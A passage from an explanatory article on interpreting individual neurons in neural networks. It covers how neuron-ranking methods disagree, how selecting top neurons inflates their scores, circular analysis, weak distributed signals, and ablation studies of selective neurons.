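| Average precision for "dog" | 0.5 | 0.63 | **0.95** | 0.5 |
| Loss after ablation | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | **0.40** |
| Activation × gradient | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.03 | **0.35** |

The probe is missing from the table because the neuron it ranks highest depends on the settings. If the L1 penalty is so strong that only one neuron has a nonzero weight, that neuron is the one with the largest difference of means, which here is the poodle neuron. If the researcher first rescales all the neurons to have the same variance, as Sajjad and colleagues recommend, the dog-leaning neuron ranks highest instead.

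### How far do rankings agree?

Real rankings agree more than these four neurons suggest, but their agreement is still limited. Antverg and Belinkov ranked the 768 neurons in each of three layers of M-BERT, a multilingual language model, for grammatical attributes such as gender and tense in nine languages. They compared Probeless with a linear probe and a "Gaussian" probe, which models activations as bell curves and adds neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves its predictions. If each method picked 100 neurons at random, all three lists would share fewer than two on average. The real overlap was higher in all 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. Of the three pairs of methods, the linear probe and Probeless usually overlapped most.

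Fan and colleagues compared six methods on three language models: Probeless, the IoU score, the Gaussian probe, and linear probes with L1, L2 and elastic-net penalties. They took the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons for each concept and measured the overlap between two lists as the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons across both. They report in their abstract that ranking methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but this describes only the best-matched pairs. Probeless and the elastic-net probe overlapped by up to 66%, and the elastic-net and L1 probes by up to 64%. For the language model BERT, Probeless had the highest average overlap with the other methods, at 0.269, which is equivalent to two lists of 50 sharing about 21 neurons. The Gaussian probe had the lowest, at 0.086, and random lists scored 0.021.

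Fan and colleagues treat agreement between methods as a sign that they are correct, especially when the methods are as different as Probeless and a trained probe. But these two may be less independent than they look. Under a strong L1 penalty, as in the example above, the first neuron a probe selects is the one Probeless ranks first, provided the two classes are the same size, as they were in these experiments. Fan and colleagues also warn that a group of similar methods could outvote a better one that finds different neurons. Since all six methods use only activations and labels, even perfect agreement among them would not show that the model relies on the neurons they select.

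More recent comparisons also find large differences between methods. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of finding neurons tied to particular languages. In the first six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, one method selected 199 neurons and the other selected 143, but only 45 neurons were in both sets.

Methods meant to measure a neuron's effect can disagree too. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), a causal ranking and one from integrated gradients put the same neuron first in just one of five models. In three of the others, a single neuron could detect the information about as well as the whole attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), but the two rankings put different neurons first. This is probably because several neurons carried overlapping versions of the same signal.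 In that case, there is no single most important neuron, and the disagreement doesn't mean that either ranking is wrong.

A method can also pick neurons consistently without picking the right ones. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that their lists of neurons ranked by average precision changed little when they drew new samples of sentences, with an overlap of about 0.8. But according to *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), mean activation is a "stable but invalid" way to select neurons, while gradient-based scores are less stable but more faithful to what the model uses.

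### Encoded or used?

Researchers often test a ranking by training a probe on its top neurons alone. If the probe predicts the concept accurately, they consider the ranking good. Antverg and Belinkov found two problems with this test.

The first is that it confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. In about half of their 156 combinations, one type of probe did better with random or even bottom-ranked neurons than the other type did with the neurons it had ranked highest. Fan and colleagues saw a similar problem in BERT. A probe identified parts of speech with 81% accuracy using 30 random neurons and 92% using 100. The best rankings scored 95% and 98%, so most of that accuracy was possible without any ranking.

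The second problem also applies to the truth probe in Llama-3-8B: a probe shows what the neurons *encode*, not what the model *uses*. To test for use, Antverg and Belinkov changed the activations of the top-ranked neurons and looked at which word the model then predicted. To turn a present-tense verb into a past-tense one, for instance, they moved each selected neuron from its present-tense average towards its past-tense average:

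*a* → *a* + *α*(*q*(past) − *q*(present))

with a larger *α* for neurons higher in the ranking. The change counted as a success if the model predicted the same word with a different grammatical value, such as "made" instead of "makes".

For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons produced the intended kind of error in 37% of predictions, while setting the same 50 to zero produced none. For English tense in the same layer, Probeless reached 38% with 30 neurons and the linear probe 39% with 60. The Gaussian ranking needed 150 neurons to reach 26%, although the Gaussian probe was generally the most accurate at reading grammatical attributes from activations. This suggests that a method that is good at finding neurons to read an attribute from is not always good at finding neurons to change it with.

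Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons that the model uses. But part of its lead comes from the test's design. Probeless ranks neurons by the difference between each neuron's averages, and the intervention changes each neuron in proportion to that same difference, so the neurons Probeless ranks highest are changed the most. The linear probe may also benefit, since it chooses many of the same neurons.

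Scores that combine activation with sensitivity seem better than activation alone at finding the neurons a model uses. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) supports this with a comparison of eight scores, each used to choose five neurons per layer.

### Three selections from 2026

SIEVE, the method from Ji and colleagues that tests labels on generated pictures, begins with a filter. For each neuron, it divides the 99th percentile of the activations (the value that only 1% of images exceed) by the median. Ji and colleagues keep the neuron if this ratio is above 10, because they argue that a neuron without a clear preference may get a misleading label. Unlike variance, the ratio doesn't depend on scale. It favours neurons whose activations are usually low and occasionally very high. The filter would therefore reject the dog-leaning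 neuron above, whose ratio is about 1.3, even though no other neuron in the example is better at ranking dogs above other things.

Without this filter, the average activation rate of SIEVE's labels on ResNet-50 fell from 86% to 78%. Any filter that removes hard-to-label neurons should raise this rate somewhat. Changing the threshold between 4 and 12 made almost no difference. Ji and colleagues don't say what share of neurons the filter discards, so it's unclear whether the 86% applies to most of the layer or a small part of it.

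Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, give the full numbers. They wanted to know what image classifiers represent when they see only a small patch of a farm or plant photograph, often one that contains little of the plant itself. They selected neurons from each layer in three steps:

1. Discard the quarter of the neurons with the lowest variance.
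2. Correlate each remaining neuron's activation with the network's confidence in its prediction, and keep the 100 with the strongest correlation, positive or negative.
3. Of these 100, keep the 50 with the highest variance.

The correlation is Pearson's *r*, the formula Bills and colleagues used to score their explanations, with the network's confidence in place of the predicted activations. The procedure cuts a layer of 2,048 neurons to 1,536, then to 100, then to 50. Because it keeps 50 neurons from every layer, it discards 80% of the smallest layer and 98% of the largest. Across the twelve layers, it keeps 600 of 11,008 neurons, or about 5%. Dalal and colleagues describe the remaining neurons as "decision-relevant", but a neuron's activation can rise and fall with the network's confidence without contributing to it. They acknowledge that the associations they find don't establish what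 influences the network's decisions.

In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) use average precision to find neurons for the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They use the 60 statements in a standard personality questionnaire, each of which belongs to one trait. A neuron scores well for extraversion if the extraversion statements activate it more than the other statements do. The cutoff for counting a neuron as selective varies with the analysis. To map where selective neurons occur in Llama-3-8B, they take the top 1,000 for each trait, roughly 0.2% of the model's MLP neurons. They take the top 10% to measure how much the traits overlap, and the top 30% for interventions. With so many neurons and only 60 statements, some neurons will score well by chance.

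The interventions again show that encoding differs from use, because changing a large set of neurons can give good control over a probe's answer but much weaker control over the model's own. Harada and Hamada raised the activations of neurons selective for one trait and lowered those of neurons selective for another. For some traits, the probe changed its answer to the first trait more than 80% of the time. When they asked the model itself to name the trait, its answer changed to the target at most about 50% of the time, and it often switched to a trait they had not targeted. Even this required changing 30% of the selective neurons across the whole model, and changing them in a single layer had almost no effect.

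### The case for selecting

The strongest practical reason to select neurons is time. Dalal and colleagues searched for logical descriptions of the selected neurons, allowing up to a minute for each search. They had 105,000 combinations of neuron, image property and setting to search, which could take up to 73 days on a single machine. Keeping every neuron would have required about two million searches, and inspection by people is even slower.

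Some scores take little enough compute to run on every neuron, which helps because a shortlist can miss what a full search would find. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) scored every pairing of a neuron and a diagnostic code in TabPFN by mutual information (how much the activation reveals about the code). Fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly associated with and selective for particular codes, but probes restricted to a few neurons missed the most selective pairs. Where the compute budget allows, it makes sense to score every neuron with a fast method and save the slower methods for the shortlist.

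Selection also makes the results easier to read. A catalogue that includes thousands of dead or nearly constant neurons would be hard to use. A labelling method that must always give an answer will also produce a confident label even for a neuron with no clear pattern.

Some researchers only want to find neurons they can use to control the model. Researchers have used Suau's expert units to steer generated text. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) used Probeless, partly for its speed, to choose which neurons to prune to remove a concept from a model. Someone who wants to change the tense of a verb needs neurons that change it reliably without affecting the rest of the sentence. For that purpose, it doesn't matter if the ranking missed other neurons that would work just as well, or if the chosen neurons are unlike the rest of the network.

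## Why can choosing the strongest neurons mislead?

A researcher who studies only the top-ranked neurons can overestimate how selective they are. The ranking also doesn't show how common such neurons are or how much information the discarded ones hold. These problems have different causes and remedies, so a study can avoid one and still have another.

### Chance inflates the top scores

Suppose a researcher measures how much more strongly each of 10,000 neurons responds to pictures of dogs than to pictures of other things, using 50 of each. A neuron's score is its average activation on the dog pictures minus its average on the others, divided by the standard deviation of its activations (roughly, how far they usually lie from their average). Suppose also that no neuron's average response really differs between the two kinds of picture, so every score would be zero with unlimited pictures.

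With 100 pictures, the scores won't be exactly zero. The network adds no randomness of its own, since the same picture always produces the same activation, but a different set of 50 dogs would give a slightly different average. The typical size of this error, called the standard error, is

√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2

If we picked one neuron in advance, a score of 0.2 or 0.3 could easily arise by chance. But the largest of 10,000 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 3.85 standard errors above the mean. With a standard error of 0.2, the top-ranked neuron will therefore score about 3.85 × 0.2 = 0.77, even though it has no preference for dogs. A significance test that ignored the other 9,999 neurons would give such a score a probability of about 0.0001.

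In a real network, some neurons do prefer dogs. If the true preferences also follow a bell curve around zero, with standard deviation *τ*, and the standard error is *s*, the best estimate of a neuron's true preference is

measured score × *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²)

When *τ* and *s* are both 0.2, the multiplier is one half. The top neuron would now score about 1.09, but on a new set of pictures it would score only about 0.54. It does prefer dogs, but only half as much as the ranking suggested. Using more pictures shrinks the problem:

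| Pictures of each kind | Standard error | Top score if no neuron has a preference | Real share of a top score if *τ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.72 | 17% |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 50% |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 99% |

Published studies fall at different points in this range. With the 1,400 sentences that Fedzechkina and colleagues used, the standard error for this score would be about 0.06, which may be why their lists of top neurons were so stable. If Harada and Hamada's 60 questionnaire statements divide equally among the five traits, each comparison is between 12 statements and the other 48, and the standard error is 0.32. Llama-3-8B has about 460,000 MLP neurons, and if they varied independently, the highest score at that standard error would be about 1.5 by chance.

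The bell curve is also a simplification, since many real neurons are silent on most inputs. Suppose instead that each of the 10,000 neurons fires on a random 2% of pictures, regardless of what they show. About 2,300 neurons will then fire on at least one of the 50 dog pictures and none of the other 50, which gives them a perfect class-selectivity index of 1. About a dozen of these will fire on five or more dog pictures.

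A researcher can check for such flukes, without assuming any particular distribution, by randomly shuffling the labels "dog" and "other" among the pictures many times and repeating the whole ranking each time. If the real top score is no higher than the top scores from the shuffled labels, it is not evidence of a dog neuron.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

An inflated score misleads when a researcher uses it to select a neuron and then reports it as if it were a new measurement. Neuroscientists call this circular analysis, or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study in which a treatment does not change the average firing rate of a group of neurons. When the researchers then split the neurons by how active they were before the treatment, the quieter ones appear to have become more active. But some of these neurons were quiet at first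 only by chance, so their activity would have tended to rise even without the treatment.

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) showed how large the distortion can be. The team used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The scans recorded activity at many small points in the brain, called voxels. The team used all the data to select voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions, and only then split the data into halves for training and testing a classifier. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with more than 90% accuracy. It did about as well when the team replaced the scans with random numbers.

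When the team kept the test data out of the voxel selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, the classifier still identified the kind of object about 75% of the time, but it could no longer identify the task. Researchers make the same selection mistake if they rank neurons on a whole probe dataset, then train a probe on one half and test it on the other, because they have already used the test half to choose the neurons.

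Circular analysis can also distort real effects. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues created a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C or D. They selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, then tested whether the selected voxels also responded more to A than to B. The test should have given a false alarm 5% of the time, but it did so in 20 of 100 runs. By the same logic, neurons selected for responding more to dogs than to trucks will tend to show an exaggerated preference for dogs over cats.

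Of 134 brain-scanning papers in five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, since the distortion from circularity may have been small or may not have affected the main claim.

Choosing neurons with one set of inputs and measuring them with another avoids this problem, because a score on held-out inputs is as likely to be too low as too high. Dalal and colleagues tested their descriptions of neurons in this way, on images they had not used to produce the descriptions. Of 48,013 pairings of a neuron with an image property, 13,164 (27%) passed their tests of statistical significance and effect size. The pass rate averaged 40% in middle layers and 12% in deep ones. A description that fits the images it came from can therefore easily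 fail on others.

However, held-out inputs usually come from the same collection, so they share its quirks. If most of the dogs in both halves are standing on lawns, a neuron that detects grass will pass the test.

### How many neurons are like this?

Testing the top-ranked neurons on held-out data can confirm that they respond clearly to a concept, but it can't show how unusual such neurons are. Suppose a researcher ranks 10,000 neurons for "dog", inspects the top 20, and confirms on new pictures that all 20 respond clearly to dogs. The researcher has found dog neurons, but knows only that at least 0.2% of the 10,000 are this clear. The other 9,980 might respond just as clearly to something else, or to nothing anyone could name. Only inspecting a random sample, or every neuron, can narrow down the percentage.

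Readers can also mistake what a reported percentage is a percentage of. The 27% from Dalal and colleagues is a share of neuron–property pairs, not neurons, and it covers only the roughly 5% of neurons they had already selected.

Under some conditions, though, a single discovery can be evidence of how many similar cells exist. If the neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston had been the only one to do so among 10 million cells in that region of the patient's brain, a team that recorded 100 cells at random would have had a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it. Even if the team had shown pictures of 100 people, each of whom activated exactly one cell, the chance of finding a cell for any of them would have been only about 1 in 1,000. Finding one would therefore strongly suggest that many cells respond to each person.

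This inference depends on the electrodes hitting cells more or less at random. In an artificial network, a researcher can search every neuron, and will find a dog neuron even if there is only one. Finding one at the top of a complete ranking therefore doesn't imply that there are many.

### Cells that electrodes miss

Electrode recordings are also somewhat biased toward active cells, because electrodes pick up the electrical spikes of nearby cells and a cell that rarely spikes is easy to overlook. Neuroscientists sometimes call such cells "dark neurons", by analogy with dark matter.

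Carandini et al. (2005), in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, summarize how Olshausen and Field tried to estimate the size of this problem in V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. The brain's energy use implies that the average V1 cell fires about once a second or less, but many studies report rates well above that even when the cells are at rest. Olshausen and Field concluded that researchers may have missed as much as 60% of V1's neurons because they searched for active ones. In other parts of the brain, less biased methods had found many more cells with low firing rates.

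In the slides *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Olshausen breaks down the estimate. He puts the share of V1 neurons missed because of low firing rates at 50–60%, the share with spikes too small to detect at 5–10%, and the share that didn't respond to the test pictures at another 5–10%. Allowing for overlap, he gives a "generous" estimate that researchers had adequately sampled 40%.

Such a search also distorts the average firing rate. Suppose firing rates follow an exponential distribution, in which most cells fire rarely and a few fire often, with a true average of 1 spike per second. An electrode that finds only cells firing above 1 spike per second will miss 63% of all cells. The cells it finds will average 2 spikes per second, twice the true average.

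The title's 85% includes both the cells researchers hadn't sampled and the activity they couldn't explain in the cells they had. Models of V1 explained about 30–40% of the variation in how the recorded cells responded to natural scenes. If researchers had sampled 40% of the cells and could explain 40% of what those cells did, they had accounted for only about 16% of V1's function. The calculation is rough because it gives every cell equal weight and assumes that nothing known about the active cells applies to the quiet ones. Olshausen and Field left open whether the unsampled cells behave differently.

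Later recordings support the claim that activity is uneven, but they don't establish how much the quiet cells matter. Barth and Poulet (2012), in *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex*, report that less biased methods had shown that a minority of neurons fire most of the spikes. A researcher could reasonably start with that minority to explain most of the spikes, but not to describe a typical neuron.

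Olshausen and Field also blamed the pressure to "tell a story", which rewards researchers for showing where a theory works and not where it fails. Interpretability researchers face the same pressure, but unlike neuroscientists, they can record every neuron in a network they have access to. If they discard quiet neurons, they can at least report exactly how many.

### A few strong neurons or many weak ones?

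Leaving out weak neurons would do little harm if they held little information. But many weak signals can add up. Let a neuron's discriminability *d* be its true preference for dogs, measured in standard deviations like the scores above. If *N* neurons all have the same *d* and vary independently, averaging them leaves the gap between dogs and other pictures unchanged but makes the random variation √*N* times smaller. The discriminability of the average is therefore √*N* × *d*, and its square is *N* × *d*². For independent neurons of unequal quality, the squares still add, provided that the observer weights each neuron appropriately:

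*D*² = *d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²

Suppose a network has ten neurons with a discriminability of 1.0 and 5,000 with a discriminability of 0.05. The strong neurons contribute 10 × 1.0² = 10, and the weak ones contribute more, 5,000 × 0.05² = 12.5.

If half the pictures show dogs, an observer who reads one strong neuron will sort about 69% of the pictures correctly. Reading one weak neuron gives 51%, barely better than guessing. But reading all ten strong neurons gives 94%, reading all 5,000 weak ones gives 96%, and reading both groups gives 99%.

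A ranking would put the strong neurons at the top but would not show that the rest matter. With 50 pictures of each kind, the standard error of 0.2 is four times as large as a weak neuron's true preference, so each weak neuron looks like one with no preference. The researcher would need 3,200 pictures of each kind to reduce the standard error to even half of that preference.

The sum of squares depends heavily on independence, however. Dogs that fill the frame, for instance, may raise the activation of thousands of neurons at once, and averaging cannot remove variation that all the neurons share. If every pair of neurons has a correlation of *ρ* among pictures of the same kind, and all the neurons prefer dogs equally, the formula becomes

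*D*² = *N* *d*² / (1 + (*N* − 1) *ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.01, the contribution of the 5,000 weak neurons falls from 12.5 to about 0.25, while that of the ten strong ones falls only from 10 to 9.2. Shared variation is substantial in the brain. According to Olshausen, the ongoing activity of surrounding cells can account for 80% of the variation in a V1 neuron's responses.

Correlation does not always destroy the information in weak neurons. If half of the weak neurons prefer dogs and the other half prefer everything else, an observer can cancel the shared variation by subtracting one group from the other. Their contribution then returns to about 12.6. A researcher therefore has to measure how much information the weak neurons hold together, rather than infer it from their individual scores.

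A linear probe that uses 5,000 neurons has to learn 5,000 weights, which brings back the danger of circularity. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that a flat boundary can always separate 100 data points in a space of 100 dimensions, even if the two groups come from the same distribution. A probe with thousands of weights and only 100 training pictures will therefore sort those pictures perfectly whether or not the neurons carry any information about dogs, so its accuracy has to be measured on other pictures.

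A probe may also read information that the network does not use. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) included a task that was simply to report the value of a single input. A probe could recover that value with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network. The random weights had passed the information along, but the network had not yet learned to use it. A large total from weak neurons is therefore only a reason to test whether the network uses them.

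### Equal roles, unequal strength

In the same work, Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether a strong signal is a good guide to what a network computes. This is hard to test in an ordinary network, because nobody knows in advance which features it uses or how much each one matters. The researchers avoided this problem by training small networks to compute several features, each with a separate output. The features were independent of one another and, in the main experiments, equally common. Once computed, each feature had the same role, which was to determine one output.

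In the basic experiment, each input was a list of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. Changing any one of those four changes the answer, so a network has to use all of them. The trained network computed both features correctly for every held-out input.

The team then measured how strongly the last hidden layer represented each feature. They used linear regression to predict every neuron's activation from the feature's value alone, and calculated the share of the layer's total variance that the predictions explained:

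*R*² = 1 − (squared prediction error / total variance)

A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reported that the share was more than 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one, although the network had learned both equally well.

Individual neurons showed the same imbalance. Most responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard one usually varied more with the easy one. A method that labels each neuron with its best-fitting concept would therefore tend to name nearly all of them after the easy feature. The hard feature might hardly appear in the labels, even though it determines half of the network's answers.

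A researcher who already suspected that the network computed the hard feature could rank neurons for that feature specifically. This might work well, because the hard feature was concentrated in fewer neurons. The bias does the most harm when the researcher doesn't know what to look for and relies on the strongest signals to find out. Lampinen and colleagues showed this effect with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. When they kept only the top two directions, the network's outputs for the easy feature were still perfectly accurate, but its outputs for the hard feature were no better than guessing until they kept at least four. They argue that sparse autoencoders may have a similar bias, since training rewards them for reproducing whatever accounts for the most variance.

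The team's interventions suggest that a feature with only 5% of the variance doesn't necessarily matter less. They calculated the difference between the layer's typical activations with a feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. This could flip the network's answer about either feature on every test input without changing its answers about the other. The hard feature needed a much smaller change, so its weak signal was enough to control the output.

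Part of the imbalance arises because networks usually learn simple features first, and features learned first tend to end up stronger. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The way the team measured strength also contributes. A network can compute the hard feature through several different intermediate steps, and a regression on the final value misses some of that activity. The gap disappeared only when the team both trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of the four inputs that determine it. This correction requires knowing the features in advance, and interpretability researchers usually don't.

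Difficulty was one of several causes. Features present in 10% of the training examples had weaker representations than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, features that the model reported earlier in its answer generally had stronger representations in the layers near the output. When a transformer answered questions about English sentences, a noun's identity explained much more of the variance in those layers than whether it was singular or plural.

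The direction of the bias can also change. Ordinary convolutional networks that identified an object's colour, texture and shape represented colour most strongly. ResNets represented shape most strongly, although they also learned colour first. When the pictures included other objects and each question had only two possible answers, ResNets instead represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. So a rule such as "strong signals are the simple ones" would fail in some networks.

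These experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, and a large model may behave differently. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of ResNets trained on ordinary photographs, which found that simpler features mattered more to the networks' decisions, though complex ones still contributed. If strength and importance often go together in realistic networks, an analysis that selects by strength will miss less there than in these experiments. The experiments still show that strength can be out of proportion to importance by a factor of ten in a network that works perfectly.

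In the 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues compare the danger to the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where the light is best. Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result is present in the computer, but nobody can read it without the key. The technique is too slow for many uses, and similar practical limits may be one reason trained networks tend to represent information more readably.

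### Where selection does no harm

Selecting the strongest neurons is the right method for showing that something exists. One neuron that responds to both photographs and drawings of spiders on new pictures is enough to refute the claim that no neuron in the network does. It doesn't matter how many other neurons the researcher searched or how untypical this one is, as long as the researcher rules out a fluke with held-out inputs or a stricter threshold. In the example with 10,000 neurons and a standard error of 0.2, chance would produce a score above 0.88 anywhere in the network less than about 5% of the time.

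The claim has to stay modest, though, because no ranking can establish that the neuron responds *only* to spiders.

Someone who only wants to control a network, for instance to change the tense of a verb, can also ignore most of these errors, because they can check directly whether the change worked. But success doesn't show that the network uses only the chosen neurons. Lampinen and colleagues warn that pushing one feature strongly can overwhelm other contributions that would normally affect the answer, so even a direction that flips every answer may be only one of several things the network ordinarily uses.

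## Does the network depend on the neurons that look meaningful?

In 2018, two teams deleted neurons from image classifiers to see whether the selective ones mattered most, and they seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

### Selective neurons and overall accuracy

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind studied three networks: a small one that classified handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network that sorted small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They calculated each neuron's class selectivity, set the neurons' outputs to zero one at a time, and recorded how much the loss rose. If the networks depended mainly on selective neurons, deleting those should have raised the loss the most.

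The networks did not depend more on highly selective neurons than on others. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where the less selective neurons tended to matter more. In the ImageNet network, deleting highly selective neurons did no more damage than deleting others. Pooling the layers may account for part of the negative correlation, because selectivity rose with depth while the damage from a deletion fell. When layers were considered separately, the negative relationship appeared mainly in the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Results were much the same with mutual information instead of the selectivity index.

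Morcos and colleagues also deleted growing groups of neurons in random order. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorize, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks with the same design and the same correct labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood deletions better than the five that did worst. Across 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to deletion correlated with test accuracy at 0.914. So the networks that generalized better relied less on any single neuron.

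The team concluded that methods focusing on highly selective neurons "may be misleading". But they tested only class selectivity, and a neuron can have a clear meaning without being class-selective. For example, a neuron that detects snow would respond to ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, so its class selectivity would be modest.

### What the average hides

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed that deleting one neuron barely changes overall accuracy, but they also measured accuracy on each class. In one of their networks, an AlexNet that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, deleting a neuron whose top images showed beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%. Accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

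These results are compatible because every class counts equally in overall accuracy. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or 0.06 points. Some classes also improve slightly after a deletion, which further hides the losses. For more than half the neurons in the last convolutional layer, deleting the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although no deletion lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

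Reporting only the worst-hit class makes the damage look larger than it is, just as picking the top neuron from a ranking inflates its score. Suppose deleting a neuron had only random effects, making 2% of a class's images go from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. With the team's 200 test images per class, accuracy would typically shift by about 1.4 percentage points, but the worst-hit of the 365 classes would lose about 4. Chance could therefore explain some of the smaller losses, but it could hardly explain a loss of 23 points. The team also deleted random mixtures of neurons, which did less damage to the worst-hit class than deleting single neurons did.

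Deleting more selective neurons tended to reduce overall accuracy less, but it reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a neuron's selectivity which class its deletion would hurt most. In networks it had not seen, the classifier was right for 38% of neurons, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. Selectivity is therefore quite informative about a neuron's role, but the classifier was still wrong for most neurons.

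Deleting neurons in groups did more damage. Deleting the five neurons that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40, while deleting random groups made almost no difference. The team seems to have used the same images to choose the neurons and to measure the damage, which would exaggerate the figures.

### Ski resorts, trees and doors

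Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* by using training images to rank neurons and other images to measure the damage from deleting them. They deleted neurons from the 512 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another image classifier. For each class, they tested whether the network could tell pictures of that class from all the rest, on a balanced test where guessing would score 50%.

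The four neurons that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. Deleting them cut accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and deleting the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, close to chance. Deleting the other 492 instead cut it only to 77.7%. The table compares these results with those for the bed neuron.

| Study | Neurons deleted | Accuracy on one class | Accuracy on all classes |
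|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 1 bed neuron | Bedroom: down 15 points | 50.6% → 50.4% |
| Bau and colleagues | Top 20 for ski resorts | Ski resort: 81.4% → 53.5% | 53.3% → 52.6% |
| Bau and colleagues | The other 492 | Ski resort: 81.4% → 77.7% | 53.3% → 2.1% |

The pattern held across the 365 classes. Deleting the top 20 neurons for a class lowered accuracy on it to 53.0% on average, while deleting the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. The 492 may still have contained information about the class. The team did not retrain the later layers after deleting the top 20, and retrained layers might have learned to use the remaining neurons instead.

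In the ski-resort experiment, Bau and colleagues also reversed the order of most labelling studies by first selecting neurons according to the damage their deletion did, then looking at their labels. The labels made sense, which is evidence that important neurons can be meaningful, but it doesn't follow that a neuron with a good label is important. Across the layer, though, neurons that ranked among the top four for many classes tended to match their labels better than neurons that mattered to one class or none.

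Their second experiment did start from labels. It used the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns random numbers into a picture, in this case of a church and its surroundings. The generator's neurons activate before the picture exists, so a "tree" label means the neuron tends to be active where the finished picture will have a tree. Deleting the 20 neurons that best matched "tree" removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had covered them.

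Almost half of the tree pixels remained, so other neurons must also help draw trees. Similarly, in a kitchen generator, a "window" neuron was inactive in many pictures that had large windows.

Bau and colleagues then set the 20 best "door" neurons to high activations at chosen places in the church pictures. Doors appeared on buildings, particularly where there had been a window, and matched the building's size and style, but almost none appeared in trees or the sky. Activating these neurons could cause a door to appear, but the effect depended on the rest of the picture. The team chose the neurons by label alone, so this experiment gives better evidence than the ski-resort one that a label can predict what a neuron does.

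### Training networks to be less selective

Deleting neurons from a finished network can't show whether the network needed selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, approached that question by changing how networks learn. They trained image classifiers to minimize

classification error − *α* × average class selectivity

A negative *α* penalizes selective neurons, a positive *α* rewards them, and zero gives ordinary training. Each network was trained 20 times at each setting, to separate the effect of *α* from chance differences between runs.

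A ResNet-18 trained normally on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With *α* at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. Accuracy stayed above its normal level until selectivity fell to 0.12, and dropped below that level when selectivity fell below about 0.10. A smaller ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 could lose 60% of its selectivity with no effect on accuracy, and about 95% with a drop of roughly 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the lowest setting, and at *α* = 5 the accuracy of the ResNet-18 dropped to about 25%.

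A penalty on single neurons might push the networks to spread the same information across combinations of neurons, like the dog-plus-car and dog-minus-car neurons in the first section. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations with the highest class selectivity. Overall, the penalty also reduced the selectivity of these combinations. But it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so the networks may have kept class-selective combinations close to the output.

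*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports a further benefit from a follow-up experiment: less selective networks also coped better with corrupted images.

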